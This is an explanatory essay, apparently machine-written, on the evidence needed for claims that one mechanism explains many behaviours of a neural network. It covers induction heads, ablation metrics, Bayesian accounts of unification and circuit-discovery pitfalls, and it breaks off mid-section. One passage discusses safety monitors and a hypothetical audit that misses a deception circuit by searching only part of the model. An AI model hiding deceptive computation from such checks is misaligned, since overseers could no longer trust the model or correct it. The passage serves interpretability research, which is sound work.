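# When one mechanism explains many behaviours of a neural network: the evidence such claims need

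## What it means for one mechanism to explain many behaviours

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Training sets the numbers inside a network automatically, so its developers can read every one of them and still not know how the network arrives at an answer. Most studies in the field examine one behaviour at a time, but some researchers make a unifying claim, which proposes that a single mechanism underlies a range of behaviours. Much of its appeal is that one explanation would replace many.

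*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that one type of component, the induction head, might account for most in-context learning in language models, the networks behind chatbots, even in large models. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. In-context learning is the improvement in its predictions as the text goes on and there is more earlier text to draw on. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes whatever followed it then more likely now. If "Maria Lopez" appears on the first page, the head makes "Lopez" more likely after the next "Maria". The proposal is bold because in-context learning covers far more than repeated names. A model can also pick up a translation task or a made-up labelling scheme from a few examples in its prompt.

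### Inside a transformer

The models in question are transformers, the design behind most current language models. Inside a transformer each token has a vector, a long list of numbers, which starts out as a code for the token itself. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and at every layer components read it and add something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, give the step for one layer in an equation that, leaving out a rescaling operation, amounts to this:

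new vector = old vector + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

The values in the vector at any point are the network's activations. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each token, it computes a weight for every earlier token, then adds a weighted mix of their information to the current token's vector. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token's vector separately, and much of a model's recall of facts seems to happen there. Since every component only adds to the vector, the vector after the last layer is a sum of contributions, and a researcher can remove any one of them. But later components take earlier contributions as input, so removing one also changes what later components add.

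A mechanism is a set of parts of the network and the operations by which they produce a behaviour. Researchers often describe it as a circuit, a subset of the network's components and the connections between them. Copying "Lopez" takes a circuit of at least two heads, because the induction head can find the token to copy only if a head in an earlier layer has recorded, at each token, which token came before it.

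Other claims are about a direction instead of a circuit. A token's activations are a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Some properties of a text, such as politeness, may vary along one line through that space. To find the line, a researcher runs the model on polite and impolite texts, averages the activations for each group and subtracts one average from the other. The position of a new text along the line serves as a politeness score. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction which controls a behaviour may not be the only place where the model represents that behaviour.

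### Removing, adding and swapping

Activations show what information a network contains. To learn whether the network uses the information, researchers intervene.

Ablation removes the contribution of a component or a direction to see what changes. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes three possible replacements for that contribution: zeros, the component's average output over many texts, or its output on some other text. Zeros are the simplest option but also the crudest, because they can put the network in a state that never occurs naturally, and the model may then fail for that reason alone.

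A drop in performance needs something to compare it with. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on artificial token sequences whose pattern they could learn only from the prompt. Setting the output of every induction head to zero reduced accuracy to chance in the two smaller models. Zeroing an equal number of randomly chosen other heads hardly changed accuracy, so the loss came from losing those particular heads rather than from losing that many heads. Without its induction heads, the largest model's accuracy fell a long way but stayed above chance, so something besides the heads classed as induction heads was contributing.

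In steering, the researcher multiplies a direction *v* by a strength *α*, adds the result to the activations *h* to get *h* + *αv*, and checks whether the replies become more polite. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two prompts and copies some of the activations from one run into the other. If the answer changes accordingly, those activations carry something that can influence it.

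### Necessary and sufficient

A set of components is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if the behaviour survives with nothing else contributing. Barez and colleagues turn both into scores. For a set of components S,

necessity = 1 − (performance with S ablated ÷ performance of the intact model)

sufficiency = performance with everything except S ablated ÷ performance of the intact model

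If a model copies names correctly 90% of the time, but only 10% of the time without S, the necessity of S is 0.89. This measure doesn't correct for chance. If a model scores 80% on a four-option test and drops to guessing (25%) without S, the necessity is only 0.69, even though the model has lost the ability entirely.

The sufficiency test reverses the usual ablation experiment by disabling everything except the proposed circuit. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of how a protein model starts a protein, describes a simple version in which the researchers set every component outside the circuit to zero and checked whether the circuit alone still produced the behaviour. A circuit's faithfulness is how much of the full model's behaviour it reproduces in such a test.

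A mechanism can score high on sufficiency and low on necessity, or the reverse. If two heads can each do a job alone, each is sufficient but not necessary, so ablating one changes almost nothing. A head that supplies basic information to every task may be necessary for all of them without being sufficient for any. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once. They also give a rule of thumb, for which they cite no study, that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in behaviour.

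"Sufficient" also has a weaker use, meaning only that changing S in a patching experiment changes the output, and this use leads to a good deal of overclaiming. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes how researchers often go on to call S "the mechanism", which implies that the behaviour needs S and that no other set of components would do. The experiment supports neither claim, because it has found one way to change the behaviour and there may be others. Patching in both directions helps, first restoring normal activations in a disrupted run and then disrupting them in a normal one.

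A patch can even produce the predicted output through a route that the model does not normally use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) discusses such a case, from work by Makelov and colleagues in 2024. The patched direction combines a part that varies with the input but has no downstream effect and a part that could affect the output but normally stays constant. Patching along this direction uses the variation in the first part to change the second, so the output changes as the researcher predicted, although the unpatched model never computes it that way. *Position* (2026), an audit of causal claims in the field, lists among the assumptions behind activation patching that there are no such dormant routes and that the components under study account for every causal pathway.

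### The four elements of a unifying claim

The scope of a unifying claim is the set of behaviours, inputs and models it is meant to cover. Olsson and colleagues meant their claim to cover transformers of any size with more than one layer, and they measured in-context learning as the drop in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Many other researchers use the term more narrowly, for the ability to do a new task from a few worked examples, so a claim about in-context learning could be true in one sense and false in the other.

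Such a claim also names a mechanism, which has to be defined independently of the behaviours it is supposed to explain. Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by testing attention heads on repeated sequences of random tokens. If they had defined an induction head as whatever produces in-context learning, their claim would have been true by definition and would have explained nothing.

The idea of sharing causes the most confusion, because "the same mechanism" can mean several things. Two behaviours may use the same components. Olsson and colleagues report this for a few attention heads in a model with 13 billion parameters, including one that copies random sequences and also links matching words across English, French and German. The behaviours may instead use the same algorithm in different components. For example, one head may match and copy names while another, some layers higher,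 does the same with items in a list. The behaviours may also share a representation, with different components all reading the same direction. Or they may share only a cause in training, if one kind of training text led the network to develop several circuits with no parts in common.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) draws on three levels of analysis from the neuroscientist David Marr that help to keep these senses apart: what a system computes and why, which algorithm it uses, and which physical parts carry it out. Agreement at one level does not guarantee agreement at the next. In the language model GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of heads that behave like induction heads but use a different algorithm. These heads take the position of the current token's earlier copy and shift it forward by one place, whereas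 the usual induction heads look for a token whose predecessor matches the current one. A test that compares only outputs would not distinguish the two. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that reproduces a model's outputs from one whose intermediate steps also match the model's own.

Finally, a mechanism may explain all of a behaviour or only a share of it. Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence separately for the claims that induction heads contribute some in-context learning and that they contribute the majority of it. A stated share also needs a unit, because "half of translation" could mean that every sentence is translated half as well without the mechanism, or that half the sentences fail completely and the rest are fine. Barez and colleagues define coverage as the fraction of inputs on which an intervention has at least some minimum effect. If that minimum is low,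 a mechanism that slightly changes every answer has complete coverage but explains very little.

### Four strengths of claim

Researchers who write that one mechanism "underlies" several behaviours may mean any of the following, in rising order of strength:

1. The behaviours fit one description.
2. The behaviours use a common component.
3. A common cause produces the behaviours.
4. That cause is the only important one.

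An invented example shows how much these differ. A small language model copies names from earlier in a text, translates words using a glossary in the prompt, and completes lists that follow a pattern. One description fits all three behaviours: the model finds the earlier item that resembles the current one and outputs what went with it. Here are four ways such a model might work, with made-up accuracies before and after an ablation.

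| How the model works | Ablated component | Names | Translation | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the designs below, intact | none | 90% | 85% | 80% |
| A separate head for each task | the name head | 5% | 85% | 80% |
| Separate heads that all rely on one word-boundary head | the word-boundary head | 6% | 4% | 5% |
| One matching head, plus memorised word pairs and lists | the matching head | 10% | 65% | 40% |
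| One matching head and no other route | the matching head | 5% | 5% | 4% |

If a network uses a separate head for each task, the description common to the heads is accurate, but it is all they share. Ablating the head that handles names does not affect translation or lists.

The three heads might all depend on an early head that marks where words begin and end. Removing that head would ruin all three behaviours, but it would also ruin grammar and arithmetic. Replacing its output with that from another prompt with the same layout would not change any answers, because the marks are the same whatever the words are. The shared dependence on this head therefore doesn't show that the three behaviours work in the same way.

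A single matching head that finds the earlier item for all three tasks is a common cause in the full sense. Replacing its output with its output from another prompt shifts the answers towards those of the other prompt in every task. But the head may not be the only important cause. If the MLPs have memorised common word pairs and familiar lists such as the days of the week, the head's necessity is 0.89 for names, 0.50 for lists and 0.24 for translation. "One mechanism explains all three" is then a fair summary for names but a poor one for translation. The strongest claim holds only where the network has no other route to the answer.

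The word-boundary head and the sole matching head have nearly identical ablation results in the table. Telling them apart requires the transplant, a check on unrelated tasks, and a run with only the proposed circuit left active.

The rising order holds for causes inside the finished network, but not always for causes in training. Suppose the three separate heads all formed because the training data contained many glossaries and tables. Leaving those texts out would have prevented all three behaviours, so they have a common cause, but the finished model has no common component to remove. Olsson and colleagues raise a related doubt about their own evidence. Induction heads and in-context learning appear at the same moment in training, but the model may then be acquiring a more general ability to combine layers, which would enable induction heads and other mechanisms.

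### What a monitor or a repair covers

Developers who believe a unifying claim may use it to monitor or repair the model. A monitor is a program that reads the activations while the model runs and raises an alarm, while a repair ablates or steers the mechanism. Either approach works for a behaviour only to the extent that the behaviour depends on the mechanism.

Suppose developers want to stop all three behaviours in the invented model with one matching head and a store of memorised word pairs. They ablate the matching head and test the repair on names, where accuracy falls from 90% to 10%. If they accept the strongest claim, they have no reason to test translation, which still works 65% of the time. In the model with the shared word-boundary head, ablating that head stops every behaviour the developers want to stop, but it also breaks much of what they wanted to keep.

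Barez and colleagues describe the same problem in safety work. A circuit that is sufficient on the test examples may miss edge cases, redundant pathways and behaviour that appears only in some contexts. A failed intervention can also go unnoticed, because a steering vector that stops working produces no error message. In their hypothetical example, a team examines 30% of a model's computations, finds no deception circuit and reports that there is none, but the circuit is in the other 70%. They recommend that such a team state what it searched, for instance that it found no deception circuit among the components and connections with the top 10% of attribution scores (estimates of how much each contributes to the output).

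## How much support unification itself gives

Philosophers disagree about whether explaining several things at once is a reason to believe a theory or only a reason to like it. Researchers who prefer one mechanism to several take a side in that dispute, often without noticing.

### Consilience, common causes and understanding

William Whewell, a nineteenth-century philosopher of science, thought unification was a reason to believe a hypothesis. He used the term "consilience of inductions" for cases where a hypothesis formed to explain one class of facts turns out to explain another class that nobody had in mind. His best-known example was Newton's law of gravitation, which explained why planets further from the sun take longer to go round it, and then also explained the shape of their orbits and why they speed up and slow down along them. Whewell thought that no accident could produce such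 a coincidence. As Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid point out in *Unification and Surprise*, it mattered to him that the agreement was unexpected. By that standard, a hypothesis gains much less support from fitting facts that its author already had in view.

Hans Reichenbach turned a similar thought into a principle in a 1956 book. Hofer-Szabó quotes the line in *The Common Cause Principle*, "If an improbable coincidence has occurred, there must exist a common ..." If both lamps in a room go out at the same moment, people look for a blown fuse, because two bulbs are unlikely to burn out together. Formally, suppose two events A and B occur together more often than they would by chance, so that P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B), and neither causes the other. According to the principle, they then have a common cause C, and A and B are independent given either C's presence or its absence.

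Suppose a shared mechanism is active in half of a model's runs, and two behaviours each appear in 90% of the runs where it is active and 10% of the others. Each behaviour then appears in 50% of runs overall, so they would coincide in 25% of runs if they were independent. They actually coincide in 41%. Among the runs where the mechanism is active, they coincide in 81%, which is the rate expected of independent behaviours (0.9 × 0.9), so no correlation remains to explain in those runs.

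The common cause principle does not seem to hold universally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle*. The encyclopedia's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* adds that something can meet the formal conditions without being a common cause. A real common cause may also lie outside the network. If long prompts trigger two separate mechanisms, the behaviours they produce will rise and fall together, with prompt length as the common cause.

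Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, argued that science helps people understand the world through unification, which reduces the number of independent phenomena they have to accept as given. Anyone can join two unrelated laws with an "and" and call the result one law, so Friedman counted only what a person could accept independently of the rest. Philip Kitcher, in 1981 and again in 1989, counted patterns of argument instead. As Blanchard (2018) summarises him in *Bayesianism and Explanatory Unification*, a unifying explanation applies the same stringent argument pattern over and over. The pattern "the network contains something that makes it do X, so it does X" is not stringent. It covers every behaviour of every network only because it leaves open what the something is.

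Friedman and Kitcher describe what makes an explanation good. A network with few independent mechanisms would be easier to understand than one with many, but being easier to understand is not evidence that any particular network has few.

### Unification as evidence

Wayne Myrvold, in *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification* (2003), tried to show that unification can count as evidence without any assumption that nature is simple. His account is Bayesian, which means that it treats degrees of belief as probabilities and revises them as evidence comes in. In his sense, a hypothesis unifies two phenomena if it makes them informative about each other when they would otherwise seem unrelated. He measures how informative two facts p₁ and p₂ are about each other by

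I(p₁; p₂) = log₂ [ P(p₁ and p₂) ÷ (P(p₁) × P(p₂)) ]

This is zero if the facts are independent, and each additional unit (a bit) stands for a factor of two. The degree to which a hypothesis h unifies them is the amount by which h raises it:

U(p₁, p₂; h) = I(p₁; p₂ | h) − I(p₁; p₂)

Myrvold then measures the support that evidence gives to h by the logarithm of P(h | evidence) ÷ P(h). By Bayes' theorem, the support from both facts together is log₂ [P(p₁ and p₂ | h) ÷ P(p₁ and p₂)]. Multiplying and dividing by the separate probabilities of p₁ and p₂ breaks this into three parts:

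support from p₁ and p₂ together = support from p₁ + support from p₂ + U

Myrvold's later paper, *On The Evidential Import of Unification* (Myrvold, 2016), shows the size of the effect with a coin example. Two reports each list the results of ten flips of a fair coin, and the lists are identical. The reports describe either the same ten flips or separate flips of two coins. Any particular list has a probability of 1 in 1,024, so neither report on its own favours either hypothesis. But the probability of getting this pair of lists is 1 in 1,024 if there was one series of flips and 1 in 1,048,576 if there were two, so the match favours a single series by a factor of 1,024, or ten bits.

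His main historical case is the choice between the systems of Copernicus and Ptolemy. Seen from Earth, Mars goes once round the sky in 1.88 years, and every 2.14 years it moves backwards for a while. If Earth and Mars both orbit the sun, Mars appears to move backwards when Earth overtakes it, which must happen every 1 ÷ (1 − 1/1.88) = 2.14 years. In Copernicus's basic system, either number determines the other, though the system predicts neither in advance. In a bare version of Ptolemy's earth-centred system, the two numbers are separate settings, and their relation is a coincidence.

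Ptolemy's actual system included a rule that tied each planet's motion to the sun's, and with that rule it fits the two numbers just as well. Myrvold accepts that it gets the same boost from them. But nothing in the rest of the system would lead anyone to expect the rule, so the system with the rule was much less probable to begin with than the system without it. A researcher who adds a rule to make a theory fit also lowers the theory's prior probability.

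### Lange's objection and Myrvold's reply

The philosopher Marc Lange replied in 2004 that Myrvold's measure leaves out the most important consideration, whether the hypothesis explains the phenomena. In one example, he compares Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in quanta with the hypothesis that there are no quanta but light happens to behave exactly as if there were. Both hypotheses make the phenomena equally informative about each other, but Einstein considered only the quantum hypothesis well supported.

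Lange also gives an opposite example. In Blanchard's version, a patient has pleuritis (an inflamed lining of the lungs) and a rash across the face. Lupus would cause both. Alternatively, flu could cause the pleuritis and Bloom's syndrome, a rare inherited disorder, could cause the rash. Lupus is the more unified explanation. But if we assume the patient has lupus, learning about the rash gives no further information about the pleuritis. The same is true if we assume the patient has the two separate diseases, so Myrvold's measure gives lupus no advantage.

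In his reply, Myrvold separates two senses of unification. A hypothesis may make phenomena informative about each other, or it may trace them to a common origin, and only the first adds to the support that evidence gives it. The evidence raises the probability of the coincidence hypothesis about light by the full amount, but that probability starts very low. In the coin example, the hypothesis that two separate series happened to match starts out 1,024 times less probable than the hypothesis that there were simply two separate series, and the evidence makes them equally probable.

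The patient's diagnosis depends on how common the diseases are. If each of the three independently affects one person in a thousand, lupus is a thousand times more common than the combination of the other two. If lupus were so rare that more people had both of the other diseases, a doctor should diagnose those two. Myrvold sees no place for a general preference for common origins, except perhaps as a shortcut for people who can't do the calculation.

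Blanchard accepts this account of updating but thinks the prior probabilities should reflect explanatory unity, because the parts of a unified explanation make one another more likely. Castellani and colleagues argue that the mere discovery of a unified theory can be evidence, provided scientists had good reason to expect that none existed. The discovery is not evidence if it was surprising because scientists didn't know how easily someone could construct such a theory.

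Myrvold's answer seems the most useful for neural networks, because it focuses on how probable several mechanisms were in the first place. Doctors can look up how common diseases are, but interpretability researchers have few such figures for mechanisms. Several mechanisms for related behaviours also need not be an unlikely coincidence, because the same training data can produce all of them.

### A worked example

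Suppose researchers have found a component that produces behaviour A and suspect that it also produces behaviours B, C and D. Before testing this, they think several mechanisms are four times as likely as one, so the prior odds of a single mechanism are 1 to 4, a probability of 0.20. They then ablate the component and measure B, C and D.

If one mechanism produces everything, each of them has a 0.9 chance of falling. If there are several mechanisms, each still has a 0.3 chance, since the ablation may do general damage or remove something that all the mechanisms need. A fall is thus three times as likely under one mechanism, and each independent fall multiplies the odds by three. Here is what different results would do:

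| Result | Odds for one mechanism | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| B, C and D are independent and all fall | 1/4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 6.75 | 0.87 |
| All three fall, but they are rewordings of one behaviour | 1/4 × 3 = 0.75 | 0.43 |
| They are independent; B and C fall but D does not | 1/4 × 3 × 3 × 1/7 = 0.32 | 0.24 |
| All three are independent and fall, and matched controls lower 0.3 to 0.05 | 1/4 × 18 × 18 × 18 = 1,458 | over 0.999 |

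After three independent falls, a single mechanism is the more probable explanation, even though the initial opinion favoured several. Its probability rises only because it predicts the results better, not because it is simpler. There is still about a one in eight chance that several mechanisms are at work.

If B, C and D are one behaviour phrased three ways, they will all disappear or all persist, and the researchers have only one result. Several mechanisms then remain the more likely explanation. A long list of test prompts can make the evidence look broader than it is in this way, and pooling data can also make behaviours look more unified than they are. Before counting B and C as separate evidence, researchers need some reason to think that B could have persisted when C disappeared.

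When D survives, the probability of a single mechanism barely moves from 0.20, even though the report that "most of the behaviours fell" sounds encouraging. D had only a 0.1 chance of surviving if there was a single mechanism, but a 0.7 chance if there were several. Its survival therefore divides the odds of a single mechanism by seven, which nearly cancels the ninefold increase from the two falls.

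A matched control repeats the ablation on a randomly chosen component of equal size. If these control ablations leave B, C and D intact, general damage no longer explains the falls well, and each fall multiplies the odds by 18 instead of 3. Without the controls, it would take eight independent falls to reach the same odds as these three, so ruling out a rival explanation can add more support than testing another behaviour.

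The figure of 0.999 depends heavily on assuming that the three falls would be independent if there were several mechanisms. But the component might be like the word-boundary head in the earlier invented model, on which every task depends. Random ablations would not reveal this. Suppose that, if there are several mechanisms, there is a 5% chance of such a dependence, and that it would make all three behaviours fall. The probability of three falls under several mechanisms then rises from about 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 20, and the probability of one mechanism drops from over 0.999 to 0.78. Checking unrelated tasks could raise it again.

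### Where unification enters the example

Myrvold's unification term adds no support in the calculation for three independent falls. In the second version of his result, which compares how well the evidence fits h with how well it fits the negation of h, the term is I(p₁; p₂ | h) − I(p₁; p₂ | not h). Given one mechanism, each fall has a probability of 0.9, and learning that B fell doesn't change the probability that C fell. The same is true given several mechanisms, where each fall has a probability of 0.3, so the term is zero. All the support comes from the separate results, each of which contributes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

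The term becomes negative if B and C are rewordings of each other. Under several mechanisms, two duplicate falls have a joint probability of 0.3, compared with 0.09 for independent falls. Under one mechanism, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.81. The term is therefore −1.58 bits, which exactly cancels the extra support the researchers would have gained by counting the same fall twice.

To gain support from unification in Myrvold's sense, researchers have to compare details that the claim does not specify but predicts will match. Blanchard retells an example from astronomy. In 1979 astronomers found that two images of quasars, which are very bright and distant objects, had identical spectra. The hypothesis that both were images of one quasar, whose light a massive object had bent on its way to Earth, predicted that the spectra would match, though not what they would be.

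In a network, the detail could be a location. Suppose a model has 32 layers, and separate searches find that layer 14 is the best place to intervene on both B and C. We would expect the layers to match if a single mechanism, at some unknown layer, produced both behaviours. If separate mechanisms were placed independently, each equally likely to be at any layer, they would match one time in 32, so the match gives about five bits of evidence for a single mechanism. The evidence is weaker if the best layer for most behaviours is somewhere in the middle anyway.

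### What flexibility costs

After seeing D survive, researchers may decide that the mechanism was only ever meant to cover A, B and C. If they drop D from the calculation, the odds become 9 to 4 in favour of one mechanism, a probability of 0.69. But before the test they had no more reason to leave out D than B or C, so the prior odds of 1 to 4 must be split among three versions of the narrower claim, leaving 1 to 12 for each. The two falls raise the odds of this version against several mechanisms to 9 to 12, a probability of 0.43. The narrower claim may still be correct, and testing it on a new behaviour within its scope would show whether it deserves more confidence.

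The problem grows with the number of behaviours. Even if ten behaviours have separate mechanisms, three will fall on average when each has a 0.3 chance of falling. A researcher who then limits the claim to the behaviours that fell will always find that it fits the data perfectly.

Predictions can also be flexible. After D survives, the researchers might say they never expected every behaviour to fall, and lower the chance of a fall from 0.9 to 0.6. This raises the probability that there is one mechanism from 0.24 to 0.36. But if they had said 0.6 at the start, three falls would have given a probability of only 0.67 instead of 0.87. They can't use 0.9 if all three behaviours fall and switch to 0.6 if one survives.

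The same applies to the definition of the mechanism. If researchers claim only that "attention to relevant context" produces the behaviours, they will find some attention head that qualifies whether there is one mechanism or ten, so the probability stays at 0.20 however many behaviours the claim covers. Olsson and colleagues' test for induction heads avoids this problem because a head can fail it.

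Conspiracy theories are an extreme case of unification, tracing a great many events to one hidden origin, and their supporters offer this as proof. Castellani and colleagues object to treating every common origin as evidence because conspiracy theories would then gain support too. They argue that unity counts as evidence only if the existence of a unified theory is surprising, and it isn't surprising if people could have built one to fit almost any pattern of events.

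### Lumping and splitting errors

The philosopher Carl Craver, in work from 2009 on how scientists sort phenomena into kinds, describes two ways to get the number of mechanisms wrong. Scientists make a lumping error when they treat behaviours as one kind although distinct mechanisms produce them, and a splitting error when they treat behaviours as different kinds although the same mechanism produces them all.

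A preference for simple explanations encourages lumping, and studying one behaviour at a time encourages splitting. Lumping seems the worse error in safety work because it can leave a behaviour untested, like translation in the earlier repair example. A team that splits behaviours with a shared mechanism will build two monitors where one would do, and may not notice that a change meant for one behaviour also alters the other.

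Craver also argues that whether two mechanisms count as the same is partly a matter of convention. GPT-2's position-shifting heads and its usual induction heads both copy what followed an earlier token, so someone interested in what the heads do could reasonably group them together. But grouping them would be a lumping error for someone who wants to predict what happens when token positions change. Anyone making a unifying claim therefore has to state the level of detail at which the mechanism is supposed to be a single one.

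### Simplicity among the explanatory virtues

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares explanations by their explanatory virtues, properties that Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard as signs of truth. An explanation must first be falsifiable and describe both real parts of the network and a step-by-step causal process. Among explanations that meet these requirements, they give most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary.

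Fruitfulness is success on data the researcher did not have when forming the explanation, much as Whewell wanted. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change would improve its balance of accuracy and complexity, which they write as log(accuracy) − complexity. They also adapt a test from the philosopher Samuel Schindler, under which an addition is ad hoc if it makes awkward data more probable but gets no support from the original explanation or from background knowledge. "The mechanism covers all refusals except those in French" would fail this test unless something about the mechanism gave a reason to expect the exception.

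Unification is a separate virtue in their framework, and they don't place it among the top three. They measure how well an explanation E connects the observations x₁, x₂ and so on by

log [ P(all observations | E) ÷ product of each P(xᵢ | E) ]

which is Myrvold's I(p₁; p₂ | h) extended to more observations. Their name for this quantity is co-explanation, and its expected value over possible data is what they call unification. They rate circuit research poorly on both, because most studies describe one circuit at a time and pay little attention to parts that several tasks share. They encourage researchers to look for more unified explanations, but they also cite work by Wojtowicz and DeDeo which found that conspiracy theories score unusually high on co-explanation. What such theories lack, in their view, is simplicity, because they need so many extra assumptions to explain away contrary evidence.

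The support that simplicity gives a unifying claim depends on how one measures simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of entities in an explanation, the number of bits needed to write it down, and the length of the shortest program that would generate it. An explanation with one mechanism and thirty exceptions has fewer entities than one with three mechanisms and no exceptions, but it may take more bits to write down.

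Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a case where the choice of simplicity measure made a practical difference. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers usually judge simplicity by how few features are active at once, which can favour splitting one feature into many narrow ones. Counting the bits in the whole description avoided the unwanted splits, because it takes more bits to pick features out of a larger dictionary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi still regard the right measure of simplicity for interpretability as an open question.

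## Why one faithful circuit does not show one mechanism

Researchers who say that one mechanism explains a task often cite a circuit that a search program found and that reproduces most of the model's behaviour on that task. But the program returns one circuit for any dataset, even if the model handles the examples in two different ways, and the usual test of a circuit may not reveal the difference.

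### How circuit discovery works

Search programs treat the network as a graph. Each attention head and each MLP is a node, and an edge connects two nodes if the output of one feeds directly into the other. GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of GPT-2, has 32,491 edges, and a model with 8 billion parameters has about a million. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the usual procedure, which has five steps:

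1. The researchers choose a dataset to represent the task. Each prompt has a corrupted partner of the same length that lacks the clue to the answer. In "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a ball to", the next word should be "Anna". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "Tom" with some third name.
2. The program scores every edge on every example. The score is the change in the model's output when the edge carries its value from the corrupted prompt instead of its normal one. Measuring this directly takes a separate run for each edge, so most programs estimate it from gradients, which give the effect of very small changes.
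3. The program averages each edge's scores over all the examples.
4. It keeps the edges with the highest averages. This may be a fixed share, such as the top 5%, or the smallest set that reaches a target faithfulness, usually at least 80%.
5. The researchers measure the circuit's faithfulness on new examples of the same task.

The faithfulness score compares the circuit with the full model and with a model in which no edge works normally:

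f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m measures performance, usually as the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a wrong one. G is the full model, C is the model with only the circuit working normally, and ∅ is the model with every edge carrying values from the corrupted prompt. If m is 4.0 for G, 0.5 for ∅ and 3.3 for C, then f = (3.3 − 0.5) ÷ (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8. A circuit scores 1 if it matches the full model and 0 if it matches ∅. It can score above 1, because the parts outside the circuit may work against the right answer, and it scores below 0 if it does worse than ∅.

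Averaging each edge's scores across examples already builds in the assumption that there is a single mechanism. Suppose the model solves half the examples one way and half another way. Edge X scores 0.8 on the first half and 0 on the second, edge Y does the reverse, and edge Z scores 0.4 on every example. All three average 0.4, so the program keeps or drops them together, and the averages don't show which edges were ever active on the same example. A rare mechanism may be missing from the circuit entirely. If an edge scores 0.8 on 5% of the examples and 0 on the rest, its average is 0.04 and the program will probably drop it. The circuit can still look faithful because it reproduces the model's behaviour on the other 95%.

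Averaging over the examples makes sense if the model handles them all in the same way. The procedure does not check whether it does, and it returns one circuit either way.

### Two tasks in one circuit

Rai and colleagues deliberately mixed tasks to find out what happens when the assumption is false. One of their datasets had 600 prompts, half of them additions such as "10 + 50 =" and half entity binding, where the prompt lists which object is in which box and the model must name what one box contains. They ran the search on Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, and kept the top 5% of edges. They also ran it on each task alone, then tested all three circuits on 200 new prompts from each task.

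| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The arithmetic and binding circuits are nearly useless on each other's task, so the model seems to use different mechanisms for the two. Yet the circuit found on the mixture works on both, and it does better on binding than the circuit found on binding alone. If researchers had believed that all 600 prompts were one task, they would have seen no reason in the faithfulness score to doubt it. Breaking the score down by type of prompt wouldn't have helped, because it is high for both. They would have found the problem only by searching for a circuit on each half separately and testing each circuit on the other half.

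The mixed circuit shares 55% of its edges with only the binding circuit, 15% with only the arithmetic circuit and 28% with both, while 2% are in neither. It is mostly the two separate circuits put together. The edges common to both may help with each task, but they are not enough for either, since the arithmetic circuit contains them and still fails on binding, as the binding circuit does on arithmetic.

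The tasks don't have to be evenly balanced. In GPT-2 Small, Rai and colleagues mixed prompts like the one about Anna and Tom with prompts that repeat a sequence of words. When the name prompts made up only 30% of the data, the circuit found on the mixture was 88% as faithful on name prompts as a circuit found on name prompts alone.

With the main scoring method, the pattern appeared in all ten combinations of model and task pair tested. No half-and-half circuit scored below 0.46 on either of its tasks, while single-task circuits scored below 0.30 on the other task in 13 of 20 cases. A cruder estimate of the edge scores reproduced the pattern in seven of nine combinations. One of the two exceptions was arithmetic and binding on Llama, where the half-and-half circuit scored 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on binding. Circuit discovery can therefore merge two mechanisms without a low faithfulness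 score to show it, although it doesn't always do so.

### Variants of a single task

Few researchers would mistake additions and boxes for one task. It is much easier to overlook several mechanisms within what everyone agrees is a single task. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks, changing the number of names in a sentence, for example, or the word order, or replacing the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". They ran a separate search on each variant and tested each circuit on other variants that differed from it in one respect. For a circuit found on variant i and tested on variant j, the shortfall is

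Δ(i→j) = f(circuit from j, tested on j) − f(circuit from i, tested on j)

They counted a transfer as a failure if the shortfall was larger than a noise floor, which estimates how much faithfulness varies with the choice of test prompts. The median noise floor was 5.6 percentage points. Here are the results for 136 pairs of variants in GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba:

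| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names (who received the object) | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions, but three quarters of the pairs come from entity binding, so the totals mostly reflect that task. All nine pairs of repeated sequences transferred both ways, so changing the prompts doesn't always bring in a new mechanism.

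The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. Three of them compare names with letters, one in each model. In GPT-2 Small, the circuit found on names scores 0.56 on letters, compared with 0.83 for the circuit found on letters. The letters circuit scores 0.60 on names, compared with 0.73 for the names circuit.

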